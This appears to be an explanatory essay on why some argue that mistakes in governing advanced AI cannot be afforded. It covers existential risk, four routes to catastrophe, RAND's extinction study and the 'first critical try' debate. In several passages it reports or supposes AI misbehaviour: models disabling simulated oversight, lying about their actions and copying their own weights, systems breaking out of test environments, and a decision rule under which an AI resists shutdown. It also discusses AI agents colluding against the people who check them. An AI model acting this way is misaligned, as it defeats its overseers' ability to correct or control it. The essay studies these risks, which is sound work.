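# Why some argue that humanity cannot afford mistakes in governing AI

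## What is meant by saying that mistakes with AI cannot be afforded?

Some researchers, officials and campaigners say that humanity cannot afford mistakes with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because the worst ones could not be repaired. People have mostly learned to handle dangerous technologies by having accidents, working out what went wrong, and changing the design or the law. On this view, a sufficiently bad mistake with AI would kill everyone or put everyone permanently out of power, leaving nobody able to work out what went wrong and correct it.

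The people who hold this view have different backgrounds. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about even in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He expected the basic disputes to stay open until it is too late to change course. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti told governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and the diplomat Ahmet Üzümcü wrote in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments must now do for AI what they have done for nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Their article appeared nine days after an AI researcher's resignation had made the subject front-page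 news. The researcher, Jacob Coxon, had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, and accused both of recklessness with everyone's lives (Associated Press, *Gambling with our lives*, 2026). Miotti's proposed remedy is a prohibition, Irving's is a pause, and Robinson and Üzümcü's is international governance.

### The terms

AI governance means the laws, standards, agreements and company decisions that determine how people build, release and use AI. People other than engineers can therefore make mistakes in governing AI. A parliament can make one by never passing a law, and a company can make one by releasing a model before it has finished testing.

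Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. AI has had leads of this kind in single tasks for years. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any person in three days. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in science, business and war as well.

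Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can occur without malfunction or malice. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose makers had mistakenly made a subgoal its supreme goal. Asked to solve a mathematical problem, the machine complies by turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

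Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that some of their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Containment had failed, but people had not lost control, because both companies could still pause some of their evaluations and add monitoring, as the Associated Press reported.

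An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could otherwise achieve, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Bostrom reached the idea by sorting risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He classes a stolen car as personal and endurable, for example, and a genocide as local and terminal. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. This excludes many events that most people would call the end of the world. A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, would be endurable in his sense because humanity could eventually recover. An existential catastrophe can also leave people alive. One of his later examples is a stable world regime that blocks further technological progress and uses surveillance to make its overthrow impossible.

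### How the idea reached the public

Bostrom's 2002 paper already contains the central argument. He observed that human habits for dealing with danger come from recurring dangers, such as wild animals, car accidents, epidemics and wars, which people learned to manage better by trial and error. That method is unavailable for existential risks because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". People are left to rely on foresight and a willingness to take preventive action, accepting its economic costs and moral drawbacks, before any disaster has shown that the action was necessary.

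Bostrom restated the point a decade later in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), writing that people would have to get their precautions "sufficiently right the first time". He thought few institutions were capable of this, and he warned that bad attempts could easily increase existential risk overall, since politicians could use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or curbs on civil liberties.

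For years, mainly philosophers and AI researchers worried about this. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, by MIRI's account the three most cited living scientists in the field. The statement does not mention second chances, and someone who thought the risk was small but worth attention could have signed it. Officials have since linked the risk of extinction to the lack of second chances. In a speech at the launch of a report in July 2026, Greminger (2026), of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quoted the statement immediately after warning that loss of control or misalignment could have consequences that are "even irreversible".

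The wide public debate came that September. On September 7 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' concern about an existential risk, according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). Coxon resigned from Anthropic the next day in a seven-post thread on X. He wrote that the companies were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" and that some of the people building it believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The thread reached more than 100 million people overnight.

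Colleagues and rivals then largely agreed with Coxon in public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him and added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that without more robust alignment he expected people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) took this as evidence that the two had never differed about the facts. By September 24, Anthony Aguirre (2026) had welcomed heads of government to the cause in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, written on behalf of the Future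 of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, and had asked them for something more practical than calls for coordination.

Sceptics reply that when AI companies talk up the danger of their products, they also advertise the products' power. That suspicion is reasonable for the two companies, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. It applies less to Coxon, an employee who had just quit and who denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt", and hardly at all to a former president of Ireland. Even when a speaker has a motive for making a claim, the motive is weak evidence about whether the claim is true.

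### A strong and a weaker reading

"We cannot afford mistakes" can mean that no error is tolerable. It can also mean that people must make errors that would end in existential catastrophe very unlikely, but may treat other errors as they treat mishaps elsewhere. Public language tends towards the first meaning. Türk, for instance, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" in place before it is too late.

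Nobody can satisfy the strong reading literally. Most errors in AI governance are ordinary. A legislature can amend a badly drafted disclosure rule, and a regulator who pursued every such flaw equally would have less time for the ones that matter. Even if the demand covers only errors that could lead to extinction, the risk cannot be reduced to zero. Bostrom points out that some existential risk is present whatever anyone does, if only from a freak event in a distant galaxy. A rule to choose the action with the best worst case is therefore useless. He notes that, followed strictly, it would have everyone partying as if there were no tomorrow, because extinction is a possible outcome of every action.

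A safety analysis cannot supply the missing certainty either, because the analysis may be wrong. Write X for the disaster and A for the analysis that finds it improbable. Then

P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed).

As an invented example, suppose analysts calculate the chance of disaster as one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand has a crucial flaw, and disaster follows in one flawed case in a hundred. The overall chance of disaster is then about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed.

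Refusing to build AI may well be the safer choice, but it could still be a mistake. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and a badly enforced ban could start a war. Someone who accepts no risk of a mistake humanity cannot recover from would therefore have to reject both building AI and refusing to build it.

The weaker reading survives these objections, and most of the serious proponents hold it. Bostrom, for example, used the word "sufficiently". Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, emphasises the example of the Manhattan Project scientists who worried, before the first atomic test in 1945, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, found this extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Browne does not blame them for accepting some remaining doubt,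 but he objects that AI scientists have no comparable calculation and report no technical means in sight for controlling a system more intelligent than people. Even the prohibition he supports would end once the public consented and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely.

*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, written in late 2024, gives an example of how unlikely disaster would have to be. It would let companies develop more general AI if they could show a regulator that its risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, a figure borrowed from nuclear reactors. That is one chance in 50,000 each year, or about 0.2 percent over a century. If one analysis in 500 were flawed, and each flawed analysis carried just a 1 percent chance of disaster, those flaws would use up the whole allowance. The weaker reading is therefore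 logically weaker than "no mistakes", but a careful company could still fall short of it by a wide margin.

### The argument in steps

Behind the weaker reading stand five premises:

1. Some errors in building or governing AI would reach everyone.
2. Nobody could correct those errors afterwards.
3. Their probability is not negligible.
4. Reducing that probability is worth what it costs.
5. Existing institutions will not do enough unprompted.

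If all five premises hold, people should act in advance, and do more than companies and governments already intend, to make such errors very unlikely. But one can accept some of the premises and deny others, and a good deal of confusion in the debate comes from treating them as if they must be accepted or rejected together.

A disaster can affect everyone and still be correctable, as a global recession is. Someone who expects AI to cause worldwide but survivable disasters can argue for strict regulation of the familiar kind, tightened after each accident, without claiming that there are no second chances. Browne does rely on that claim, writing that the opportunity to avoid extinction "will not be offered to us a second time". Christiano said that if people permanently lost control of superintelligence, then "most people could die". This satisfies premise 2 because the loss of control is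 permanent, however many people survive. The premise does not have to cover every failure. In his phrase about another warning shot, Miotti assumes that people can learn from some failures, but he worries about a later one that they cannot learn from.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers supports work on AI safety without settling on a probability of extinction. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says that he does not know how worried he ought to be, and that until recently climate change troubled him more. He nonetheless joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because the stakes are so high. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. This is a good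 argument for spending some mathematicians' time, but justifying measures that cost the world economy a great deal would require a firmer probability and some confidence that the effort works.

For that reason, premise 4 must always refer to a particular measure. In 2023 the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, called global control of AI unwise and unlikely to work, because many nations would refuse to join and because action against one existential risk can create another, including war. Someone can accept all of this and still believe that the danger is real. The institute favored continuous communication and cooperation between countries and developers, which is much less demanding.

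An economic argument supports the premise about institutions. Safety from extinction is a public good, which means everyone benefits from it regardless of who pays. A company that slows down to make its models safer bears the whole cost but, as Bostrom argued, captures only a small fraction of the value. Even a large country is in much the same position, and people not yet born cannot pay anyone. Türk accordingly judged companies' self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter covered by Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). Cornelia Walther (2026), in *Tech Companies Can't Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone*, likewise thinks it a mistake to rely on a handful of firms. Anthropic would answer that it has committed to putting safety before speed when the two conflict. Amodei's response to Coxon suggests that they disagree mainly about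 whether companies can be relied on, since they seem to hold similar views of the danger.

Governments may do better than companies, and Robinson and Üzümcü are encouraged by governments' record with earlier global risks. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement of priorities by The Elders, Robinson's group of former leaders, attributes the present trouble to a failure of political leadership and international cooperation, which politicians could correct. Bostrom was less hopeful in 2002, when he doubted that institutions shaped by other dangers would work for this one. Governments did build arms control and public health systems that work tolerably well, but only after Hiroshima and centuries of epidemics, and premise 2 rules out learning from disaster in this way.

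## Which mistakes could harm humanity as a whole, and how?

Writers on AI risk describe four main ways human error could lead to an existential catastrophe. A developer could lose control of a misaligned system. Weak safeguards could let someone use AI to build a weapon of mass destruction. A small group could use AI to seize power and keep it permanently. Or people could hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI that they lose their influence over the institutions that govern them.

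Each route to catastrophe is a chain of events, and evidence for one link does little to support the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore calls for a separate argument at every link. An AI that beats experts on a test may still be unable to cause a disaster, and a disaster that kills millions may still leave billions alive. The paper also divides existential catastrophe into extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. After an irreversible collapse, the survivors can never restore a viable civilization. Under permanent disempowerment, people may even be prosperous, but they have no real influence over the future and no realistic way of getting it back. How plausible a route looks depends heavily on which of these outcomes it leads to, because killing everyone is much harder than putting everyone out of power.

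### A misaligned system takes power

The first route starts when a developer uses a capable AI system without knowing what goals it pursues. This can happen without a public release, because a model doing AI research inside the company may have access to code, computing power and the training of its own successor.

Misalignment can arise because developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want, or because the system learns the wrong lesson from good examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second cause with an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location.

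It may seem odd that a system with a mistaken goal about coins, or about mathematics, would try to take power. The usual explanation is that power helps with almost any goal. Money, computing power and freedom of action make most tasks easier, and a system that people have shut down can no longer pursue anything. Let *c* be the chance that the system's goal comes about if it lets people shut it down, and *w* the chance if it gets free of their control. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt to get free succeeds, and suppose that a failed attempt leaves the goal with no chance at all. A system that picks whatever makes its goal most likely will resist shutdown whenever

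s × w > c.

With invented values of 0.9 for *w* and 0.1 for *c*, resistance is the better choice once its chance of success exceeds about 11 percent. The inequality doesn't depend on what the goal is or on any hostility to people, so the argument covers many goals. It also implies that a weak system and a strong one with the same goal will behave differently. A system with a 5 percent chance of getting free will comply, so its compliance is little evidence of what its goal is.

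Not every AI system would have a reason to seek power or resist human control. A system whose goal includes leaving people in charge would gain nothing by resisting them, and one with a small, finite task may have no use for extra resources. It is also unclear whether language models maximize anything so single-mindedly. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat power-seeking as dependent on the system and its constraints, and they reject the claim that every capable AI must resist intervention. Developers are trying to build systems that would not resist, but they cannot yet give strong, quantified assurance that they have succeeded.

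An AI system with a reason to take power also needs the ability and the opportunity to do so. A report by Bengio and colleagues lists three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the system enough access and authority. An agent managing cloud computers has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks.

On this route, recovery becomes impossible once the system can defeat every attempt to shut it down, either because copies of it are running where nobody can reach them or because it controls the means people would use to stop it. This could happen before anyone has died. At the extreme, the system would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to disempower all of humanity if it tried.

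The evidence for the early steps towards a loss of control comes mostly from laboratories. Models that researchers told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about their actions. In at least one study, a model copied what the researchers had described as its own code and weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) to new servers. These experiments are better evidence of what models can do than of what they are inclined to do, because the instructions pushed them towards the behavior. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control, partly because AI agents failed at long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

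That conclusion rests on research published before December 2025, and the part about long tasks is now out of date because agents can work alone for far longer. The break-outs at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 also reached real computer systems. But they fell well short of demonstrating the combination of abilities a takeover would require, which includes carrying out a long plan while people try to stop it. Experts still disagree about whether AI will ever have that combination and whether monitoring would detect it in time.

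### Someone uses AI to make a weapon of mass death

On the second route, the AI may do exactly what its user asks, and the mistake is giving that user its help. A developer might release a model with filters that a determined person can get around, or publish the weights, so that anyone can run a copy and remove the filters. Someone who wants to kill on a huge scale then gets expertise they lacked. They must still obtain materials, produce a working weapon and release it. A pathogen would also have to spread faster than health authorities could contain it.

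The evidence is strongest for the claim that AI could give people the expertise to make weapons. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of specialists at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make weapons. Researchers have also used AI to design a substantially modified virus from scratch, although it infects bacteria and is harmless to people. Specialized biological tools are less well protected than chatbots. Only 3 percent of the 375 tools in one survey had any safeguards.

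It is much less clear how much such knowledge would help an attacker. Early experiments found that people using AI had little or no advantage over people using only the internet. A later one found a substantial advantage on harmless tasks that stand in for steps in acquiring a weapon. Laws and treaties prevent researchers from testing the actual steps, and some experts think the need for equipment, controlled materials and laboratory skill would still stop most novices. Governments can also make the later steps harder, for instance by having suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders.

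Several steps on this route cannot be undone, but humanity could still recover from them. Nobody can recall published model weights or a contagious pathogen that has spread around the world, though vaccines, quarantine and isolation could still save a great many people after either event. Humanity would be unable to recover only if the survivors were too few or too scattered to sustain a population, or could never rebuild. The evidence that AI can help with virology does not directly show whether a pandemic could go that far.

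### A small group seizes power

Rulers have always needed other people. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers who will follow him, and a dictator needs police, tax collectors and engineers who turn up for work. Coups and dictatorships have failed when enough of those people refused to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check on rulers' power.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could staff an army or a government with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Insiders could build secret loyalties into systems that others then adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI with outstanding abilities in strategy, weapons development or hacking. The initial mistake might look routine, such as a defense ministry buying military AI without specifying whose orders it must refuse, or a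 company letting a few executives use its strongest model without anyone checking what they do with it.

A successful coup in one country would be a disaster, but not yet a disaster for humanity as a whole. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class even authoritarian surveillance of hundreds of millions of people as generally recoverable, and a tyranny as existential only if it is stable and nobody can remove it. A coup therefore becomes irreversible when the group in power no longer depends on anyone who might refuse to cooperate and no outside power can remove it.

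The second condition is harder to meet because other states would resist, and some of them have nuclear weapons. Tyrannies also often end when the dictator dies and his heirs quarrel. Machines could keep enforcing the regime's rule after its founder dies, but that helps only a regime that has already overcome its rivals. Anyone who doubts that AI could give one group a decisive strategic advantage over every other state should also doubt this route.

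Efforts to block the second route could make the third easier. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, describes a scenario in which governments need more surveillance to stop rogue users of dangerous AI, and that surveillance then expands through "mission creep". The tools needed to find every secret laboratory would probably also let a government find its opponents' meetings.

This route has the least direct evidence of the four. *International AI Safety Report 2026* has eight chapters on particular risks, and none is about people seizing power, although the chapter on loss of control considers that someone might deliberately instruct an AI to undermine human control. The omission is only weak evidence that the danger is small, because researchers can test what a model knows about virology but have no comparable test for what a head of government would do with an obedient army of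 machines.

### People give up their influence step by step

On the fourth route, people give power to AI voluntarily, usually for good reasons, rather than having it taken by a misaligned system or a small group. A hospital lets AI read its scans because AI makes fewer errors, and a ministry lets it assess benefit claims because it is faster. Organizations that hold back risk falling behind competitors that use AI.

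*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how such choices could add up to an existential catastrophe. It argues that institutions serve people partly because of votes and consumer choices, but also because they need people to function. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, companies need workers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. A government that treats its population badly enough loses revenue and recruits. If AI did the work instead, institutions would be under less pressure to serve people, even if elections still took place on schedule. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue, which can neglect their citizens because they hardly need to tax them.

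Losses in one area would then cause losses in others. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and weaker laws would speed up the replacement of workers. This could happen without any AI scheming against people. Once strikes, boycotts and votes no longer affected the institutions that would have to change, people could not reverse the process even if most of them wanted to, and they might pass that point without noticing.

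The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden, overt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe another gradual process, one that needs no final shock. In either gradual process, a regulator could test every new model for its ability to take over the world, correctly pass them all, and still fail to prevent the catastrophe.

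So far, there is evidence that people delegate tasks to AI and that this can harm them individually. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumors unaided after several months of working with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct a mistaken AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Both effects could make it harder for people to supervise AI. But national studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, and Bengio and colleagues consider it highly speculative that individual losses could add up to society-wide damage. They discuss gradual loss of control only briefly, since their chapter on loss of control deals with AI that actively undermines oversight.

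Delegation is also often reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep real power to decide, ways to replace the systems, and institutions able to revise the whole arrangement. A hospital, for example, can cancel a contract. A slow process also leaves time to respond, which a sudden takeover may not. But cancelling becomes harder as staff lose the skill to do the work themselves and other organizations come to depend on the work being done at machine speed.

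In November 2026, the heads of leading AI companies argued publicly about deliberately handing decisions over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on a debate about whether people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Some people at Anthropic, Mills wrote, believed that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take on decision-making power. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman opposed this, warning against a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control", according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

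Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will" to AI, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused the rival chief executives of speaking in slogans, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

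Anthropic's CEO mainly distinguished governing from doing tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but thinks it "clearly desirable in many cases" to give it more freedom in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He argued that this would save many lives. That is the best reason for delegating anything to AI, because insisting that a person decide also harms people when a machine would decide better. He also said that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, to limit job disruption and to restrict AI's ability to develop more powerful AI on its own.

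Wang, Altman and Amodei all say they oppose handing society over to AI, but the fourth route does not require anyone to support a handover. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about the same tasks that Amodei would allow AI to do. A self-driving car takes no power from voters, but if AI writes the software, designs the drugs and runs the offices, people lose the bargaining power they had because they were needed, whatever the constitution says. Anthropic said that Claude, its AI model, was writing more than 90 percent of the company's code by September and speeding up work on the next model. The company could presumably take that work back, but only by slowing down, and the slowdown is likely to be greater with each new model.

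### Would a disaster become an extinction?

The most direct test of the last link comes from RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy. In its study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to refute a hypothesis of their own: that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. Societal collapse did not count. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

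The team examined three means of killing. It found no plausible way to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that ended the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland.

The researchers found extinction by pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and they thought the species could eventually recover from a few thousand. To leave only 4,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million. The researchers judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone, but that an AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. They could neither show that this was a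 likely route to extinction nor rule it out.

The third means was climate change. Ordinary warming would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic made each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The RAND text in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls this "a true extinction threat" that might refute the team's hypothesis, but adds that AI's role is unclear.

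The team concluded that in all three scenarios an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He concluded overall that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible.

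These findings support the best argument that humanity would survive. People are numerous, live almost everywhere and adapt quickly. Those who hear of a plague can isolate themselves, and a small number of survivors is enough to continue the species. An attacker that needs people to run power stations and repair computers would also undermine itself by killing them. Europe recovered after the Black Death killed about a third of its population, and survivors of a modern disaster would have libraries and machines to learn from. Even Grey and Segerie, who take existential risks seriously, cite research estimating that a collapse with no recovery is extremely unlikely.

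The argument is strongest against the second route. A terrorist group that started a pandemic would probably die in it or lose the means to hunt down survivors, so humanity would most likely survive even a terrible attack. The RAND text includes two qualifications. An attacker could combine methods, for instance by aiming nuclear weapons at the places where people had survived a disease, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

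The argument is much weaker against the first route, because a hostile system would still be there after the disaster. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning group, made this objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The group argued that an AI could likewise gain control first and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

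The comparison has limits. The bombing came after four days of invasion by an existing army. The Observatory suggests that an AI might manipulate people, or steal money and hire them, but does not otherwise show how it would acquire comparable force. A reader also objected that RAND had deliberately studied only the means of extinction, and that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools. Both are fair points about whether a capable AI could take control, but neither makes the survival argument hold once it has. The Netherlands regained its freedom because foreign armies drove the occupiers out, and humanity as a whole would have no outside army to help it.

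Loss of control would also remove most of the obstacles that RAND identified. An AI that already ran governments and factories would control the physical systems it needed and have no need to hide, and it could take decades to build robots to replace its human maintainers. The only one of the four requirements left would be the objective of causing extinction, and even that might be unnecessary. RAND thought that nobody could accidentally produce enough greenhouse gas to cause extinction, partly because the producer would have to conceal the work from human observers. An AI with nothing to fear from observers could do it as a side effect of another project, much as Bostrom's calculating machine killed its user in order to do a calculation. Alternatively, the AI might have no reason to harm anyone and might leave people comfortable for as long as the species lasts. This would still be an existential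 catastrophe if people could never regain control, and the first, third and fourth routes can all lead to it without anyone else being killed.

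## Could people learn from a failure and try again?

People make most technologies safe through trial and error, but Bostrom said existential risks rule it out. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought trial and error worked so well that societies should often rely on recovering from harm instead of trying to prevent it.

Learning from a failure and trying again worked in October 2026 for PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. Security researchers who had audited the code with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, and emergency fixes came out on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Within days attackers had broken into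 a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported a mass attack.

Programmers could still write a fix for the flaws, and website owners could still install it. Even if attackers had hijacked thousands of sites, people could have restored them from backups and then patched them. After a failure involving a very capable AI system, people might not be able to undo the damage and fix the problem.

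### The argument that there is only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that people could not learn from a bad enough failure with artificial superintelligence (ASI) and try again. He reasons that people can learn only from experiments they survive, so they must develop their safety methods, and study their failures, on AI that could not kill everyone. They must then rely on those methods with AI that could, when a bad enough failure would leave no researchers to study it.

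He claims that people may not learn enough from weaker systems, not that they learn nothing. He supports this with the history of space probes, which engineers also cannot bring back and fix.

NASA designed the Viking 1 lander, which reached Mars in the 1970s, to accept software updates by radio. On November 11, 1982, after the lander had worked for about six years, controllers sent an update to stop its aging battery from discharging too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna now pointed but never regained contact.

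The case shows that a repair channel can break like any other part, leaving people no better off than if they had never built it. For AI, the repair channels include retraining, monitoring and the off switch. A developer who promises to patch mistakes later is assuming that no mistake will affect the patching. But one lost lander is little evidence of how often this happens, and a designer could reduce the danger by adding a second channel that doesn't depend on the first. The loss also didn't stop NASA from building more probes. However, the example understates the danger from a misaligned AI, which, unlike the lander, might have a reason to disable whatever people use to correct it.

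Yudkowsky's other space example, about testing, is the $813 million Mars Observer, which NASA lost contact with in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidizer vapors, which built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could put the probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness. They also knew the relevant physics essentially exactly, whereas AI developers understand what goes on inside their models much less well.

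Yudkowsky answers the objection that AI will offer many attempts with the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest faster than French commanders had thought possible. France could have survived losing any one skirmish, but its preparations and battles together made up a single attempt at the war. Although the invasion was gradual, with one battalion crossing after another, France had no time to redesign its defenses.

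### When would there be a first critical try?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, but he denies that this alone is a reason to worry. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, he gives the example of sipping from a new bottle of water. If the water contains deadly poison, the drinker cannot learn from the mistake, but people drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. The same reasoning applies to a small experiment near a supervolcano if there is good evidence that it cannot set off an eruption.

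The worry about AI therefore also depends on the claim that failure is reasonably likely. People usually defend this claim by arguing that developers cannot learn enough in safer conditions. But people sometimes can learn enough this way. Carlsmith points to the moon landing, which succeeded the first time because engineers had worked in lower-stakes settings that closely resembled it.

He places the first critical try at the moment when AI first has a decisive strategic advantage. Until then, people are safe because AI could not take over if it tried. Afterwards, they are safe only as long as it does not try. They will not necessarily know when this moment arrives, and getting through it once is not enough if someone then builds a more powerful system. Carlsmith distinguishes four forms of the advantage:

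- Unilateral: one AI agent could take over without help from any other.
- Coordination: a group of agents could take over by working together, and they are able to work together.
- Short-term correlation: if a group of agents all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating, nearly everyone would lose theirs.
- Long-term correlation: the same would happen if they all did so over a long period.

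He asks which of these people could avoid while still using superhuman agents throughout the economy. He thinks they could avoid a unilateral advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system, and that they should try. That would be difficult if one system could copy or improve itself very quickly, or started far ahead of the others.

A coordination advantage is harder to avoid, partly because preventing a unilateral one may require using AI agents to check each other. Stopping a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender, and supervising an assistant whose work nobody understands may take another AI. These agents could then win if they all joined forces. People could rely less on such agents by using tools that have no goals of their own, or technology whose workings people can verify. They could also prevent agents from communicating privately,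 although Carlsmith doubts this would work on highly superintelligent ones.

Cutting communication does not reduce short-term correlation, so that advantage is even harder to avoid. Many agents could seek power at about the same time because a war or natural disaster had made success more likely for all of them, or because one agent's attempt had prompted others to join. A long-term correlation advantage would be more dangerous if it existed, since agents could cause the disaster without acting at nearly the same time, but it is easier to avoid. If two agents break out six months apart, people have time to deal with the first before the second breaks out.

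On this analysis, people can probably avoid needing to trust any single AI system, but it looks much harder to avoid needing to trust them as a group.

### Weaker systems come first

Paul Christiano also accepts that there will be a first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he complains that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the claim that people cannot learn anything about alignment beforehand. In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky calls that reading a misrepresentation. The two still disagree about how much people can learn beforehand.

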